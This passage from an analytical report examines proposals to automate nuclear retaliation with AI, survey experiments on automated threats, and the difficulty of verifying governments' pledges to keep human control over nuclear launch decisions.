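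His argument about data is more persuasive. In Go, both players can see every piece on the board. But before a nuclear war, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the networks that connect them. The system would have to make its most important judgment when its information was least reliable.

O'Brien also lists cheaper ways to keep control after an attack on Washington, all of which would leave the launch to a person. The government could build more mobile command posts, restore midair refueling to the president's aircraft, or give submarine captains a "letter of last resort", a sealed instruction to open if the government no longer exists.

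The Pentagon showed no interest in the proposal. Shanahan, then head of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said nobody in the department supported AI more strongly than he did, but nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019).

Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to draw attention to an aging command system. He also argued that critics expect AI to be perfect but accept that people make mistakes, and that layers of safeguards could contain AI's errors as they contain human ones. The comparison is fair only if the layers fail independently, which two copies of the same program usually would not do.

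The pair returned to the subject in March 2024 with a War on the Rocks article titled "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever". Their proposal never became policy, but it is a counterexample to the common claim that nobody wants a machine to decide whether to retaliate.

### Do automated threats work better?

Horowitz, a critic of the 2019 proposal, and Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University later tested whether such a system would give a country an advantage. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three survey experiments in Britain.

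The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

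Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said whether they would support crossing it. Members of the public read one version, while each member of Parliament read both, in random order, because that sample was small.

| Sample | Date | Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for crossing the red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
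| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament | October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation |

In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% of those who read about the ordinary one. The automated-threat group also estimated the chance of an accidental Russian launch to be 13 points higher. The second study left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision, which may have made the two versions seem more alike.

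Puzzlingly, the politicians became more willing to back down without finding the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the attacker. The politicians may also have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by citing an unprecedented machine.

The experiments show that automation can have a moderate effect on people who believe it is in place, but not that a real government could create that belief. Participants read that the system was on, whereas a real government would be unwilling to prove it by sharing its code, since an enemy might find a weakness. It would also be tempted to bluff. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) argues in response that the threat need not be certain, because a reasonable chance that the system is real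 could make an opponent hesitate.

They do not conclude that anyone should build one. They want NATO countries to avoid automated launch themselves and to rehearse responses to a threat of this kind. In their view, nuclear-armed states should strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, which would reduce their reasons to automate. They suggest that governments could also announce sanctions in advance against any country that builds such a system, and negotiate a binding ban that each member writes into its own law.

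### Who gives something up?

The United States gives up very little today by making the pledge. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the country has planned extensively for decapitation and trusts its forces to carry out a president's order, so removing the human decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues more broadly that nuclear use will always depend on political leaders, whatever happens to technology or law. But a political leader could install an automatic system, as Soviet leaders considered doing.

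Other governments have more reason to automate retaliation. McGuire thinks automation may suit Russia because its leaders do not trust their own people to fire. North Korea has a small arsenal, and its leader has good reason to fear decapitation. The country's September 2022 law on nuclear forces orders an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system, although "automatic" could as easily mean standing orders to officers as a machine. The constitution it published in November 2026 strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over the nuclear forces, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). Neither Russia nor North Korea has made a pledge that clearly rules out automated retaliation.

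China pledged to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it may have had a reason not to. In August 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported concern that Beijing was rejecting limits on AI because it might be considering automatic retaliation in case a first strike killed its leaders. There is no public evidence that China was building such a system. Still, with its relatively small arsenal and fear of a disarming strike, China resembles the vulnerable country in the table more than the United States does, so Xi probably conceded more than Biden did in the Lima statement.

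The American position could also change. US confidence rests largely on submarines, and McGuire is "profoundly worried" that AI will learn to detect their faint traces in sensor data, perhaps within five to 10 years. Pranay Vaddi does not think this is close, but says that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. If submarines became easy to find, the case for automatic retaliation would get stronger in the United States, Britain and France, which have made the widest commitments against it.

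Under the pledges, a vulnerable country could still give officers authority in advance to retaliate if the leadership died, which the Lima statement would allow. It would give up the extra certainty of automated retaliation, which does not depend on officers who might hesitate or disobey. That certainty matters most to leaders who distrust their officers.

How well a pledge could restrain a government also depends on why it wants the system. A government that wanted to frighten its opponents with the threat of automatic launch would have to announce the system, and so break its promise in public, but one that only wanted to reassure its own leaders could keep the system secret.

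## Whether the commitments could be verified

A government that secretly automated its nuclear retaliation would break its pledge of human control, and other governments might not find out until the system fired. Arms control treaties usually address this through verification, which means using methods a suspicious party would accept to check that another party keeps a commitment. None of the pledges on AI and nuclear weapons provides for verification, and according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), governments have not agreed on any accountability mechanisms.

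### Four claims an outsider might check

A promise of human control combines four claims: no system can launch a weapon without a person, a person makes the decision to use it, the AI that informs the decision is limited or tested, and none of this changes in a crisis. The evidence for each is different.

The claim that no system can launch weapons on its own leaves the most physical evidence. Launch centers have key switches, safes and code devices, and engineering drawings show whether a signal could bypass them. A country's own weapons inspectors can examine all of this. A foreign visitor might be invited to see one launch center but could not tell whether the others had the same wiring. A government that wanted to cheat could also leave every switch in place and add a second route, such as a receiver on the missile that accepts orders from a computer. The command rockets of the Soviet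 Perimeter system suggest that such a route is practical.

Equipment reveals little about whether a person makes the decision, because that depends on how people behave. Written procedures name the person who decides, and recordings of exercises show how long that person had, what they asked and whether they ever rejected the software's advice. A leader's staff and senior commanders have this material and legislators may see some of it, but foreign governments have only what their spies obtain. The material is also easy to fake. A state can publish a procedure it doesn't follow, and a leader who agrees to the only option on the screen looks much like one who has thought it over.

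Evidence about AI's role is mostly digital: software inventories, contracts, test results and logs of each program's output to its users. Contractors and military testers each see part of it, and the public sees almost none. In March 2026 Richard Correll, by then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The arms control advocate Kimball (2026) quotes the sentence in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. It mentions the analysis of vast data streams but doesn't name any program. A full inventory would also have to include the conventional platforms, intelligence systems and information networks that Shanahan wants leaders to examine. A government could leave a program out of the inventory, or test one version and install another.

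There can only be indirect evidence of how a government would act in a future crisis. The best such evidence is in standing orders, contingency plans and unused software settings, but few people outside a small group of planners would see them all. If Perimeter had an automatic trigger for use only in crises, as some former Soviet officials said, an inspector who visited at any other time would have found officers in charge. A government that made the commitment honestly might also change its mind in an emergency.

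### Why rivals can count missiles but not inspect software

Rival governments have verified limits on nuclear weapons for decades. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes methods that range from very intrusive inspections to entirely remote monitoring. Inspections enforced the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and remote sensors monitor for nuclear tests.

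Countries can count each other's missiles because missiles are large and slow to build. A satellite can photograph a silo under construction or a submarine in a shipyard. A country that wanted a real military advantage would need many extra missiles and would have to hide them for years. Kimball therefore thinks that remote intelligence could verify a freeze on long-range launchers among the five treaty-recognized nuclear states. By Kimball's count, the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 launchers each, China has about 550 including empty silos, and France and Britain have about 96 between them.

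Inspectors may be able to take a measurement when a photograph cannot settle a question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two had different warhead arrangements, which inspectors told apart with a neutron detector. Any trained expert could compare such a reading with an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer a neural network, but their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

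Inspectors can count missiles, but command software has no visible shape, and a technician can copy or replace it in minutes. The same computer can run a version that waits for an officer's decision or one that doesn't, so an inspector who approved a program in the morning could not know whether it was still in use that afternoon.

Inspection would also reveal too much. To establish that software cannot launch a weapon, an inspector would have to learn how the country authenticates orders, which communication links carry them and what happens when those links fail. An enemy could use the same knowledge to cut off the leadership from its nuclear forces. Inspections could therefore increase the fear of decapitation that makes automatic retaliation attractive. Counting silos reveals much less, because rivals can already see where they are.

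Even when weapons can be counted, verification depends on governments agreeing to it. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's buildup as key obstacles to extending the treaty. Panda and McKeon likewise conclude that the main barriers to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

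### Would intrusive inspection fail?

Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that countries should not rely on one. AI development happens indoors, mostly for civilian purposes, so satellites cannot detect it. Even highly intrusive inspection would not work, because inspectors would have to view the code actually running on each computer, and a determined adversary could easily disguise the code's purpose. A country that kept such an agreement would also give up useful software without knowing whether its rival had done the same.

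Lin is mainly concerned with AI that could help a country destroy its rival's forces in a first strike, such as software that finds submarines. A pledge of human control is sometimes easier to verify than an agreement to ban such software, because it requires checking that a person is present rather than that software is absent.

The argument against verification is weakest for the claim that no system can launch without a person, because if the last step before launch is mechanical, an inspector can examine it without reading any code. Suppose a country had 400 silos and hid a bypass in 20 of them. Inspectors who could recognize a bypass would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one if they examined 10 silos at random, and more than a 90% chance if they examined 50. But a bypass at a single command post might control every missile, and inspectors might not know that the post existed.

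Lin's point about disguised code matters little for verifying that a person makes the decision, because even an inspector who read every line would not know whether the leader ever rejects the software's advice. The inspector would learn more by attending an exercise, although a government could rehearse it for the visit.

Lin is right about limits to AI input. An undisclosed program might run on an ordinary office computer, and even full access to a machine-learning model would not show an inspector how it reaches its answers. Testing is slightly more promising. Perry World House notes that the standards and testing practices for AI are already partly public because much of it comes from private companies, so governments could refer to them in an agreement. They would then agree on what counts as tested, but they could not confirm that a rival's military had installed the version it tested.

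Inspection could not show what would happen in a crisis, because its results would hold only until the next software update. People can change their arrangements just as fast; a leader could hand launch authority to a general with one telephone call. Missile treaties never solved this problem either, but they worked because a country that decides to cheat on missile numbers needs years to build the missiles, which gives its rival time to respond.

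### Weaker evidence

Governments that cannot get proof could still collect evidence that makes cheating harder or riskier.

| Method | Best evidence about | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges of doctrine and definitions | What each government thinks it promised | Unofficial US and Chinese glossaries exist, but no official shared definitions |
| Demonstrations of procedure | Whether a launch needs a person | Precedent in nuclear testing, none known for AI in launch procedures |
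| Observing staff and exercises | Whether people still do the work | Possible with existing intelligence methods |
| Secure hardware and cryptography | Which program a computer runs | In commercial use, but no known use between nuclear rivals |
| Incident hotline | How a government explains a malfunction | US–Chinese channel agreed in September 2026, staffing unclear |
| Intelligence | Hidden programs and crisis plans | Long established, but incomplete and hard to share |

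If states exchanged descriptions of their doctrine, they could check them against later evidence. If China had told the United States that an officer confirms every satellite warning, for example, finding a warning center with no night shift would cast doubt on that claim. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilizing, and back any shared principles with safety standards and oversight. The red lines that American and Chinese experts proposed in September 2026 would need this kind of detail before anyone could check them. A single exchange would prove almost nothing, because a false description is easy to give. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts, which could at least compare each year's account with the last.

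The State Department's arms control bureau sponsored early work on voluntary steps of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) proposes a set of confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz think such measures may suit AI better than formal arms control for now, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology.

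In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Panda and McKeon propose a new exchange among verification experts. Militaries could also demonstrate a launch procedure to foreign visitors. Officers in a mock launch center would receive a practice order, one of them would refuse to turn a key, and the visitors would see that nothing happened. This would show that the human step works in that center, but the host government might have built it for the visit, and real launch centers might work differently.

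It is harder to fake the staffing of a whole force for years. Analysts can observe shift changes, housing and radio traffic around launch sites and warning centers. But the staff might have no real authority, so their presence proves little. Their disappearance from a site that stayed active would be a strong sign that machines had replaced them.

A technician can swap software in minutes, but secure hardware can help detect the change. When a computer starts, a tamper-resistant chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. Altering even one character of the program changes the fingerprint. An inspector can compare the fingerprint with that of the version both governments approved, without taking a copy of the program away.

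This would be useful for a simple program that checks codes or requires two officers to respond. For a machine-learning model, the inspector could confirm that nobody had changed it but still not know how it would behave in an attack. Each government would also have to trust the chip, which a rival may have made or modified, and the check would not cover an undeclared computer. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a program has a certain property without revealing the program. That might ease the secrecy problem, but only for properties that mathematicians can define exactly, and whether the president really decides is not such a property.

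A hotline would produce evidence only after something went wrong. A government's explanations would gain some credibility if they repeatedly matched what its rival already knew. But a government could use the hotline to pass off a deliberate act as an accident.

Only intelligence gathering targets what a government is actively hiding. An agent or an intercepted message might reveal a secret launch system, but the history of Perimeter is discouraging because even insiders disagreed about it. A government that found proof might be unable to publish it without exposing its source, so its accusation could sound like propaganda.

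### Checking at home

American overseers can see much that a foreign inspector cannot, including code, war plans and the people who use them. The U.S. Code's *Chapter 24*, on nuclear posture, requires the secretary of defense to brief the congressional defense committees by 15 March each year on the strategy, plans and options for using nuclear weapons. Committee members could use that briefing to ask which parts depend on AI.

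Through fiscal year 2031, the president must also make sure Congress receives certain required reports 60 days before any change to those plans that carries out decisions from a Nuclear Posture Review Implementation Study. Officials might argue that this duty does not cover the less formal strategy review of 2026. Senator Gillibrand's bill for fiscal year 2027 would also require notice to Congress before the military deploys high-consequence AI.

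Audits examine more of the system, but little of their content is public. In a heavily redacted report, the DoD Inspector General concludes in a heading that nobody can use compromised command-and-control materials to launch nuclear weapons, but the text beneath it is blacked out. According to the report, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs gave an assurance that there was "no chance of an illegal, unauthorized, or accidental launch". Only readers with the right clearance can judge whether the evidence supports such absolute claims.

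The military must also certify nuclear systems before operating them. That process suits software that stays the same, but engineers retrain machine-learning models, and a careful certifier would have to test a model again each time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard framework for such tests, which the Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM would apply. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates decisions about the arsenal between the Pentagon and the Energy Department. Under this plan, STRATCOM would help judge software that its own commanders want to use, which is a good reason to involve outsiders too.

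*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer 2025) reports that semi-independent reviewers with access to classified information have twice examined US safeguards against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken launch. Congress required both of these "fail-safe reviews". The first ran from 1990 to 1992 and apparently led the Navy to later add coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines. Such reviews can therefore change equipment even when the public hears almost nothing about them.

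Congress ordered the second review in the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. Its aims included preventing nuclear use after a false warning, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022). The Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress was briefed. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet been briefed, but the Initiative is probably better informed because it worked with Congress to create the review. The Trump administration had made no public statement about the findings when Berghofer wrote, so outsiders could not tell how closely the reviewers had looked at AI.

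The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new fail-safe reviews designed with AI in mind. Earlier reviewers may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. All three assumptions become doubtful when a model's answers shape what officers believe.

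Other nuclear-armed states could review their own safeguards without a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Berghofer knows of no comprehensive review outside the United States. France publishes the basic structure of its safeguards, which separates the chain that secures the weapons from the chain that carries out orders. The French government also reports to Parliament on the safeguards. Britain has no single public document that describes the basic structure of its safeguards.

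China has more public information for checking the US commitment than the United States has for checking China's. Chinese analysts can read American statutes, hearing transcripts and redacted audits, while China publishes nothing similar about its own command system.

### A limit on accidents

A few weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, proposed a standard that engineers could test. The United States and China would agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, whether or not humans are in the loop. They would then set a measurable limit, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year.

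The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators originally required particular safety features, such as backup systems, without considering how likely each sequence of failures was. A 1975 study began to quantify those risks. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once per million years of reactor operation. A rule of this type specifies a result and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. The commission gives the example of a requirement that a parachute open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

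Analysts would calculate the risk of an accidental launch by drawing an event tree, which starts with one fault and traces what happens if each safeguard works or fails. The table uses invented figures to show the worst branch when the fault is false threat data from an AI system.

| Event | Chance | Yearly risk of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system reports a false threat | 1 in 10 per year | 1 in 10 |
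| Backup systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Officers fail to catch it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The leader orders a launch because of it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |

This fault alone would bring the yearly risk up to the limit, and Saltini and Pan would add the risks from every other fault. If officers trusted the software too much and missed 1 error in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the yearly risk from this fault would rise to 1 in a million, ten times the limit.

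A government could not confirm that the risk was below the limit just by waiting, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without an accidental launch. It could test some of the separate steps. For example, if officers caught all of about 300 planted errors, it could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1 in 100 under the same conditions. The overall risk estimate would still be wrong if the analysts treated safeguards that share a flaw as independent.

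Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human and organizational failings, which is why regulators kept some fixed requirements. They also accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

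Rivals could not verify each other's compliance with the limit, because each government would calculate its own figure from secret data. A fully automatic system might also meet the limit in these calculations, so the limit cannot replace a rule that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The limit would be more useful within one country. STRATCOM could estimate the risk with and without a proposed program, and reject the program if it increased the risk.

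### Technical barriers

Other specialists want to put physical or automatic barriers, called firebreaks, between AI and nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are developing a list of options. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* says the partners will assess proposals for the United States through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. They will then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures could work there.

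Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, gives examples of what such barriers might be. AI that assists early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. Militaries would not use AI-assisted software to select targets for war plans, or to choose new ones after a nuclear war had begun. Arms Control Today suggests that the major nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on firebreaks. Its *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that agreements must turn the political principle into operational safeguards.

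A physical gap would be easier to verify than any rule about software, because an inspector would look for a cable or transmitter rather than a few lines of code. The inspector would still have to visit secret sites and rule out hidden connections. The gap would also not protect against bad information, since an officer could read a false warning on the screen and pass it on by telephone. A ban on targeting software would address part of that danger, but Lin's objection fully applies to it, since planners could run the program on any computer.

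### The value of a pledge that nobody can check

An unverifiable pledge can still be useful if governments have little reason to break it, as predicted in AI Frontiers. Its effect would then be mainly domestic. An engineer ordered to remove a confirmation step, or a lawyer reviewing the contract, can cite the leader's promise. The pledge may also lead to something better. ChinaTalk presents the US–China agreement as only a starting point, and Scharre and Depp, interviewed by War on the Rocks, call the growing acceptance of human control modest progress.

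A pledge to keep human control also needs less verification than a limit on missiles. A country that kept to a missile limit might find its own forces too weak if a rival secretly built 500 extra missiles. If the rival instead secretly automated its retaliation, the country would have no reason to wish it had automated its own. It would be more exposed to the rival's false alarms, but that would also be true without a pledge.

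Saltini and Pan reply that, without a measurable limit on risk, promises to keep humans in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Governments that believe they have dealt with the problem may put less effort into testing their systems. The assumption that nobody wants to cheat is also least reliable for a country that fears a decapitation strike or hopes to make its threats more effective, which Schwartz and Horowitz think is possible.

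False confidence in the pledge would do the most harm during a war. An American president might approve a conventional strike near Chinese command posts, believing that a person in Beijing would judge the warning and wait to find out what had been hit before China retaliated. If software had taken over that judgment and the strike triggered retaliation, the pledge would have contributed by encouraging the strike.
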